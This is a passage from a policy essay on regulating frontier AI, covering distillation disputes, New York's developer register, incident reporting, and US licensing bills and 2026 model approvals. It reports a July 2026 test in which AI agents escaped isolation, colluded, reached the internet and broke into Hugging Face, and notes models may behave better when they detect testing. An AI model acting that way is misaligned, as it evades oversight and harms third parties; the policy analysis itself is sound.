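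DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that distillation is common across the industry. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

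Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that laboratories routinely distill their own models, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The accusations also no longer come only from the companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes a September 8 advisory in which the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models.

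How much copying contributed to the Chinese models is much less certain. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic contends that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with the laboratories and supports export controls on chips. The number of exchanges shows how hard someone tried to copy a model, but it is weak evidence of how well the copying worked.

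Even very large distillation campaigns would add little to a compute count. If each of the 151 million answers were 1,000 tokens long and the teacher had 200 billion active parameters, generating them would take about 6 × 10^22 operations. Under the European rule for synthetic data, that would add less than one percent of the threshold to the student's total. If copying on this scale transfers dangerous abilities, the regulator will need another way to find out about it.

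One way is for companies to compare what they see. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Schiff, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, announced on July 23. Rival companies may fear that exchanging information or agreeing on joint action breaks antitrust law. The bill would exempt sharing information about AI security risks, provided a company acts in good faith and only to prevent, investigate or reduce those risks. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, after giving written notice. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption.

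Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who have each put forward a version of the FRONTIER Act, cosponsor the bill. Google is the only leading AI developer listed as an endorser. The bill would be useful because each company sees only the queries to its own models, and a laboratory that distilled from three companies' models might not stand out to any of them. But the bill permits companies to share information without requiring it, and it wouldn't change what counts toward a threshold, so a developer that had already distilled a capable model would still not have a frontier developer's duties.

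### Computing spent when a model is used

A developer or user can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and choosing the best answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent of the visual reasoning puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI. The same trained model solved 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle.

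None of the three texts counts this computing. The American definitions cover training and modification, and the European total covers work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Whether an operation counts can therefore depend on what happens to its output. For example, the European guidelines count the computing a model uses to write a million solutions if a developer privately trains a new model on them, but not if a customer requests the same solutions and uses them directly.

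Running a model many times on one problem takes little computation compared with the thresholds. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time. That takes 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and a single chip performing 10^15 operations per second could finish in less than three hours. Yet the best of the 1,000 attempts may be far better than the first. The gain is largest where the user can easily check answers, as with a computer program that can be tested by running it, and smaller where it is hard to tell which attempt is right.

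Computing at use has a limit that computing for training lacks, because the user must supply it again for every problem. A criminal group with a few chips could run long reasoning on a handful of tasks but not on millions. That makes mass misuse more expensive, but it offers little protection where one good answer could cause serious harm. A company that keeps its weights private can cap how much reasoning each customer uses, but users of an open-weight model set their own limits.

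## Writing a register: what developers must disclose

A law that says which developers it covers must also say what they have to tell the government. New York's register of large frontier developers, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a good example because it is already law and fits on about a page.

### New York's register

The full rules are in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A large frontier developer may not build, release or run a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without an up-to-date disclosure statement on file. A company that trains its model in Texas therefore has to file if it sells a chatbot built on that model to New Yorkers, but not if it uses the model only in Texas, however powerful the model is.

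A ban on working without a filing sounds like a license, but the section gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. A developer that fills in the form and pays its share of the costs can carry on. The form asks for:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
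- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom must receive the government's inquiries.

The ownership rule depends on whether the company's shares trade publicly. A private developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, and everyone who held that much in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more, and most large listed companies have none. If a foreign government's fund owned 20 percent of a private laboratory that then went public, the fund would drop out of the state's file at the next renewal. American securities law fills most of this gap, because anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares has to report it publicly.

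A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the frontier model gets a new owner. A laboratory that sells its model would have to file again, though the form has no space for saying which model it sold. A developer that gives a partner a copy of the weights, or has one stolen, would not have to file again because it still owns the model.

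The registered companies pay for the system in pro rata shares, but the section doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If running the system cost $5 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would owe $500,000, a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. It is unclear from the text whether the list will include their owners.

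A new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) runs the register. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. On September 21, the governor named Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to use it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it.

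A very small staff can keep a list of perhaps ten companies, but the office also needs people who understand frontier models to read the companies' incident reports and risk assessments.

### What an official can do with the list

Suppose a hospital network reports on a Sunday that an AI agent is attacking its computers, and nobody knows whose model it is using. An official with the register can call someone at every large developer that day and ask them to check their logs. The official could also use the ownership records to find out if an investor under sanctions holds a tenth of a developer. Because the list is public, a journalist or a competitor can notice when a company with a very large model isn't on it.

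The official wouldn't learn which models the companies are training, what those models can do or where the computers are. The form asks for office addresses, so a data center in Texas won't appear unless it is also the company's headquarters. To find out whether anyone planned to train a model ten times larger next spring, the official would have to call the contacts and ask. Section 1428 makes the first contact responsible for receiving such inquiries but sets no deadline for answering them.

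Most of the companies on the register will already be well known, since a company with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue is usually famous. California has no register, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out, but its officials can still identify a developer like OpenAI. For now, the register is useful mainly because it records contacts and owners and creates a duty whose breach is easy to prove. A prosecutor might need months to show that a company's safety testing was careless, but can quickly show that it never filed a form.

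New York could make the form much more useful without a new law. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Morrison Foerster describes DIGIT's power to add reporting requirements as broad. DIGIT could try to use that power to ask for each planned training run, its expected compute and its location. A developer might argue in court that the legislature meant a list of companies, so an explicit amendment would be safer.

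### What incident reports add

The more revealing duties are elsewhere in New York's RAISE Act. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. California allows 15 days. Both states require a warning within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

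New York's 72-hour deadline suits this purpose better. A thief can move a stolen model abroad in hours, and an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control could do a lot of damage in 15 days. Engineers won't know everything that happened after three days, so the first report will often be incomplete. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, also sets a 72-hour deadline and lets developers amend their reports.

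The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company could therefore have no duty to report the theft under that heading until somebody was hurt. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the condition in both cases. States that copy California's law should drop it too, because officials need to know about a stolen model while they can still warn the people it might harm.

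*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block risky hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the research model took more than 10^26 operations to train, this looks like a reportable loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. It wouldn't be one in California, because nobody was injured. A register of companies would have given officials only OpenAI's name and phone number, which they already had.

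New York's two duties also cover different companies. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue has to report incidents but doesn't have to register. DIGIT might not know the company exists, and then it couldn't notice a missing report. Asking every frontier developer to register, but charging the fee only to large ones, would solve this at very little cost.

### What safety frameworks add

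A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer will find and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Both New York and California require large developers to publish one. In it, the developer must explain, among other things, which test results would count as a sign of dangerous ability, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The two states' framework requirements are identical, according to Morrison Foerster.

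An official can use a framework to compare what a company promised with what it did. But the company chooses its own promises, and one framework usually covers many models. Developers publish information about a particular model later, in a report that accompanies its release. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

Every three months, large developers in New York must also send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally. This is the closest the state comes to learning about a model before the public does. But DIGIT receives only a summary of the company's own assessment. If a company starts using a new model the day after filing, almost three months may pass before DIGIT reads anything about it. The summaries may also leave out models still in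 training.

### Registering models before training

In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a different kind of register, a national registry of large AI models, so that the government could see what companies were building before it decided how to regulate them. Registering models takes more work than registering companies, because a company may train several large models a year and change each one many times. But it lets officials ask about a specific model and, if that model is later used in an attack, look up who made it and when.

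President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 came closer to registering training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to report that work to the government. It also had to report how it protected the training run and the weights, who owned and held the weights, and how the model performed in tests where experts tried to make it misbehave. A much lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

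The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 chips each performing 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. An official could compare the cluster reports with the training reports and ask why a cluster that size had no declared training run.

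In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter and having them cover work planned for the next six months, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. New York's register is less informative but harder to end, because that would take a vote of the legislature or a federal law that overrides it.

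The European Union has the strongest duty of this kind now in force. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the European compute threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before a large pretraining run begins, so the notice should often arrive before the model exists. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

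The notification duty began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce it for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies. Providers of models that were already on the European market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The Act is aimed at companies that put models on the market, which leaves a gap that New York's law doesn't have. An investment firm in Frankfurt that trains a large model purely for its own use probably doesn't have to notify anyone, whereas in Manhattan it would have to register if its model and revenue were large enough.

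### The federal registry

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a national register and follows New York's almost word for word. Developers would have to disclose the same names, owners and three contacts and pay a fee, and the bill would also require a published list. Developers would have to renew every year instead of every two, and would have 90 days to file after first becoming "large". The daily fine for not filing would be ten times New York's. Like New York's, the national register would leave out training plans and data centers.

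| Design | What the government registers | Does it hear before training? | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Large developers | Not about particular models | List of companies | Law, with a January 1, 2027 deadline |
| Biden's 2023 order | Training plans and large clusters | Yes | Nothing | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Models above the compute threshold | Often | List of models | In force, and enforceable since August |
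| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Large developers | Not about particular models | List of companies | Bill, since revised |

Representative Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version, isn't formally attached to the new one, Hashim and colleagues report. Whatever happens to the bill, Congress should add the order's questions about training runs and clusters to the register if it wants early warning. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model already knows the answers, so it would need only hours to fill in the form.

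### What to publish and what to keep secret

The case for a public register is that outsiders can check it, whereas a confidential one depends entirely on the officials who read it. A former employee who sees that a company isn't on the list, or a customer who knows the company has a model the Commission hasn't listed, can report the omission.

But publishing every detail would be dangerous, because a list of unfinished models, with their locations and security arrangements, would be very useful to a spy. Companies would also write less candidly about their failures if competitors could read the reports. New York exempts both incident reports and the quarterly risk assessments from its public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information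 about incidents, though the register has so few companies that readers may be able to guess which one had a particular incident.

The register could sensibly publish the names of companies and released models, and keep training plans, locations and incident reports confidential. The FRONTIER Act usefully limits access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. A government office that collects every frontier laboratory's plans becomes a target itself, which is a reason to ask only for details that officials will use.

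### One state or many

Developers have complained for years about the prospect of fifty different state laws. One aim of the July FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance, is to avoid such a patchwork. So far, the states have mostly copied one another. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's law aligns directly with California's, and CSIS found that bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share the same priorities.

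Some duplication would remain even if Congress acted, because the revised FRONTIER Act wouldn't override stronger state laws. If the revised act keeps the July version's register, a large developer could have to file nearly the same form with the federal government every year and with New York every two years. New York has a good way to avoid such duplication for incident reports. DIGIT can designate a federal rule as equivalent, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule, and does so, also meets its New York duty. Section 1428 has no such arrangement for the register and would benefit from one.

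A more serious problem is that a report sent to one state may never reach the others. If hospitals in Ohio face an attack by an escaped AI agent, officials there can't read what the developer told New York. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is well placed to do this because it is part of a financial regulator and already has discretion to pass incident reports to other government bodies. The states wouldn't need to build a new system or wait for Congress.

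The plan would cost little and is worth trying if New York first checks the law in each receiving state. New York's exemption from public records requests binds only its own agencies. If another state's law lacked a similar exemption, a competitor or a foreign agent could request the report there. New York could require a written promise of confidentiality before sharing anything, and could send states that can't make that promise an urgent warning without the technical details.

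## Writing a license: what developers must prove, and when

To get a license, a developer has to convince an official that its work is safe enough, whereas a register only requires it to report facts it already knows.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model might help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but the results are mixed. If the developer needs a license, it must resolve the doubt before releasing the model. If officials only have the power to ban dangerous models, the developer can release it unless they show that it is dangerous. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing would be excessive for the models of that year. By December 2026 Congress had proposals for licensing and proposals for a power to ban dangerous models.

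### The application

A legislature has to decide what the license covers. A framework published by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley in September 2023 would have licensed companies. Those building advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have registered with an independent oversight body, which could have audited them. To hold a license, a company would have had to test models before release, manage risks, control its training data and report incidents. With perhaps ten frontier companies to license, officials could examine each one carefully, but they could not examine models it had not yet built.

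Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing individual projects, and only the largest ones. The proposal borrows from how American regulators approve drugs and aircraft. A developer would need approval before starting a large training run. After training, experiments would have to show that the model is safe, and the developer would need a second approval to deploy it. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after release. Salvador expects serious difficulties, including developers who deploy without permission and experiments that give unreliable results.

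In an application to train a model, the developer might state how much compute it expects to use, how it will protect the weights, what abilities it expects the model to have, and which test results would make it stop training. Setting stopping rules at this stage is especially useful because the developer hasn't yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and has less reason to explain away a bad result.

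The law also needs a rule for when the agency is late. Under American drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The same split would suit AI. Developers could begin training after 30 days unless the agency objected, but they couldn't release a model until the agency approved it. An overworked agency would then delay releases but not training, though some training runs would start before anyone had read the application.

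### Permission to train or permission to release

Decisions about a release rest on tests of a finished model, so they are easier to defend in court. But a release license doesn't cover unreleased models. It would not have prevented July's break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved were copies of such a model. A company could also use an unreleased model for years to write its software and run its research.

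A training license covers such models, but officials have to guess what the models will be able to do. If officials refuse a license whenever they can't rule out danger, they will refuse nearly every application. Delay is also expensive. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $960,000 a day, so a 90-day review that left them idle would cost about $86 million. That is more than the $56 million it would cost, at the same price, to do the 58-day run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example. A company could reduce the loss by applying early or using the chips for other work.

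Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize approvals already practiced in Washington. The draft SAFE AI Act, which three House members released a day earlier, would step in sooner by having government evaluators test models before a company deploys them internally or externally. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

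The start of internal use is probably the best time for the main check, because the model exists but few people have used it. Internal use is hard to define, because engineers run a model constantly while training it. A law could define it as starting when the model begins doing the company's own work, such as changing its software or running experiments without a person approving each step. A lighter license before training could cover only security and the testing plan.

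### The evidence

China has more experience than any other country with approving AI models before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

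To pass the test in a Chinese technical standard of February 2024, a company had to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and show that at least 90 percent of the answers were acceptable. Many of the risks concern content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. This is a release license, because the rules don't apply to models that a company never offers to the public in China.

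China's system shows that a government can handle hundreds of applications if it decides beforehand what counts as a pass. It is a much less helpful model for managing catastrophic risks. A pass rate of 90 percent allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. A censor might tolerate that, but it would be an absurd standard when the bad answers are instructions for making nerve gas.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, contains a more general standard, though for judging a developer's safety practices, not for granting permission. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in expected benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes.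 But two honest experts could easily disagree tenfold about that chance, and if it is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails.

The standard also allows a model whose benefits already outweigh its risks, even if the developer has ignored a $1 million safeguard that would halve the danger. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The FRONTIER Act should add a similar duty.

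### Who judges the evidence

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organizations, the private bodies that assess developers' safety practices, instead of licensing the developers themselves. An applicant would have to submit its testing methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Each "very large" developer, the bill's top tier, would then have to hire one of these organizations. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the organization could see unredacted records at any time.

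The smaller of the "large" developers would need only a yearly audit by a competent third party. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verification organization also judges whether the company's practices are good enough. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework.

A verification organization would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives it a strong reason to look hard for problems, but also to list every conceivable defect so that it can later show that it reported the one that mattered. Officials reading a long list of warnings might not know which ones are important.

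The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, as listed companies do their auditors, and a verifier known for harsh reports may lose business. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit assessors and help fund them. Congress could go further by having the under secretary assign verifiers, who would be paid from a common fund that developers pay into.

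The MONITOR Act also relies on verification organizations. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI draft would put the government's own evaluators inside the companies. A company can't replace a government evaluator with a friendlier one, and the evaluator can use classified information about what terrorists or foreign spies are trying to do. But people who spend every day in a company's offices may come to share its views. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and rotate the senior ones to limit this risk.

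| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Needed before release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release | Not needed |
| Who tests or assesses | Verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Verification organizations |
| Does it cover internal use? | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal deployment | Emergency orders can restrict it (July text) |
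| Government safety standards | License conditions | Binding | None binding in the revised version |
| Status in December 2026 | Senate bill | Discussion draft | House bill, since revised |

### Conditions and renewal

A license can allow some uses of a model and restrict others. Anderljung and colleagues propose matching a model's deployment to its assessed risk, so a regulator might let a company offer a chatbot to everyone but restrict its strongest hacking abilities to vetted security firms. Other conditions could limit how long a model works without supervision or require the company to keep logs of dangerous requests.

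The SAFE AI draft goes beyond conditions on a single model. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

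Resources are easier to measure than capabilities, but a limit on chips alone wouldn't slow progress much. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a company with a fixed number of chips can do the equivalent of six times as much training a year later. A useful limit would also have to count the AI agents working on better methods, since they could speed up these efficiency gains.

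Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it would drop by more than 90% in that time. Congress could bring in the evaluators much earlier and leave the harder rules on growth for later, because evaluators can learn a lot before there is a final standard.

A license also needs an end date, because new tools or new attacks can make an approved model dangerous. Yearly renewal is simple to administer, but the rules should also require a new review after specified events, such as a large gain on a test of hacking skill, a theft of weights, or a decision to publish them. Otherwise, a serious change could go unexamined for 11 months. Publication should get the strictest review because it can't be reversed.

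### Suspending a model

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is the emergency order, which under the July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute, in specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A verification organization that found such a risk imminent would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

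Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order suspending a model on March 1, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days, on April 15. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, that lasts until July 14. The secretary would need to make a new finding to keep the model suspended after that. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

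The bill defines "imminent" as a "present or impending" catastrophic *risk*, so a model that could already help terrorists make a weapon next year arguably qualifies. Congress should make that reading explicit. Otherwise, a court might take "imminent" to mean a disaster within days and quash an order because no attack was close.

These powers apply to more developers than the verification system does. The secretary could suspend the model of a laboratory with no revenue, but that laboratory wouldn't have to hire a verifier, so the secretary might not learn of the danger in time. The July text also makes the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised bans, but it could prevent a president from using a faster power in an emergency.

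Other proposals also include blocking powers. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes emergency authority, effective almost at once, for serious and immediate danger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined such a power with a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Unlike the December proposals, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. Anthropic's draft bill was weaker. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder.

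Even a developer that obeys an emergency order completely can't stop copies of the weights that are already online.

### When nobody knows what proof would be enough

All these designs require someone to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and nobody can yet say what evidence would be enough. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework has the same problem. It included evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate", a check on models that the government wants to buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the plan's most important requirements relied on methods that don't yet exist.

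It is hard to prove by testing that a model will almost never give a dangerous answer. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get one and all of them fail, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in a million, they need three million attempts without a success. Even then, the result applies only to attempts like theirs. A criminal can keep searching for unusual wording that works, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

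A license could require developers to follow a careful process instead of proving that their model is safe. An inspector can check that outsiders tested the model, that the company secured the model's weights and that its managers acted on bad results, even if nobody can calculate the remaining risk. Britain similarly requires operators of offshore oil platforms to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that they have identified the main hazards and controlled them. A developer could follow the process and still produce a dangerous model, but the requirement would prevent much ordinary carelessness.

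A regulator could also license a model provisionally and gather evidence as more people use it. Suppose it allows 10,000 users at first, each making 20 requests a day, so that after 30 days it has records of six million requests. If none led to a dangerous answer, the rate of dangerous answers to similar requests is probably below one in two million, and the regulator can admit more users. This works for failures that someone notices quickly, but it wouldn't catch a user patiently planning a biological attack, and it can't work for open-weight models.

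Blumenthal and Hawley later chose to collect evidence first. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a federal testing program so that Congress could base regulation on test results. Under the bill, a later plan would recommend standards and licensing requirements based on those results. Testing first makes sense if dangerous models are still some years away. But models are already breaking into other companies' computers, so it would be safer to impose a few basic conditions at the same time, such as protecting the weights.

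Dean Ball would make certification voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could withdraw the license of any body that ignored violations. Several bodies could try different standards, so the government wouldn't have to pick the right standard at the start.

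Ball's plan would probably attract large companies, which have the most to lose in court. A small, secretive laboratory with few assets to seize, or a developer that never sells its model, has little reason to join. The legal protection would also take away one way for victims of misuse to get compensation. The SAFE AI draft, by contrast, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Both rules could apply at once, because Ball's protection concerns misuse by customers. But for catastrophic risks, voluntary certification is a poor substitute for a requirement, because the developers who most need checking can stay out.

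### The people behind the license

Any of these systems needs people who can read the evidence and argue with the developer's engineers. Suppose ten companies each submit six models a year, and ten specialists spend six weeks on each model. That is 3,600 weeks of work a year, which would take about 80 specialists working 45 weeks each. At $300,000 per specialist, including overheads, they would cost $24 million a year. Congress could easily afford that, but hiring them would be harder, since AI companies want the same people and can pay much more.

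Private verifiers would take over some of this work, but the agency would still need experts to tell a good verifier from a bad one. A June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have formally established CAISI, put it in charge of licensing verifiers and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

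The July bill gave the job to the new under secretary instead. On LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that a single line in the definitions creates the position. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, for licensing verifiers and for deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment. None of the nine sections in the summary from Congresswoman Trahan's office deals with funding.

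An agency without the staff to write better standards would probably copy the industry's own. It might also approve models it didn't understand, or hold up safe ones for months. Congress should fund the staff as soon as it passes a licensing law, and start the legal deadlines only once the staff are at work. In the meantime, Congress could give CAISI's existing evaluators temporary authority to test the most capable models.

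## A test case: American approvals of AI models in 2026

In 2026 the United States government began deciding when companies could release particular AI models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Officials relied on export rules, private requests and a review framework that they declined to publish.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic shares Mythos with selected partners only | The company's own choice |
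| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on reviewing frontier models | Voluntary for companies |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires an export license for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts named partners from the license for Mythos 5 | Narrows the binding order |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | A government request |
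| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Ends the binding order |
| July 8 | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for broad release | Informal approval |
| August 4 | Officials go through a review framework with AI companies | Voluntary |
| September 29 | Six companies sign an accord with the president | Voluntary |
| December 31 | Deadline for the six to hire outside safety auditors | Voluntary |

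### An order that disclaimed licensing

Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April led to an executive order on reviewing new models before release. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would reportedly have made the reviews mandatory. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 made them voluntary, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

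Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits this clause to David Sacks, who feared that the biggest laboratories would use a licensing regime to their own advantage.

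The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, which went against the spirit of the order but probably not its wording.

### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that block risky hacking requests and pass them to an older model.

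On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg's account as carried by News Times, quotes the letter's central demand that, until further notice, Anthropic get a license before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

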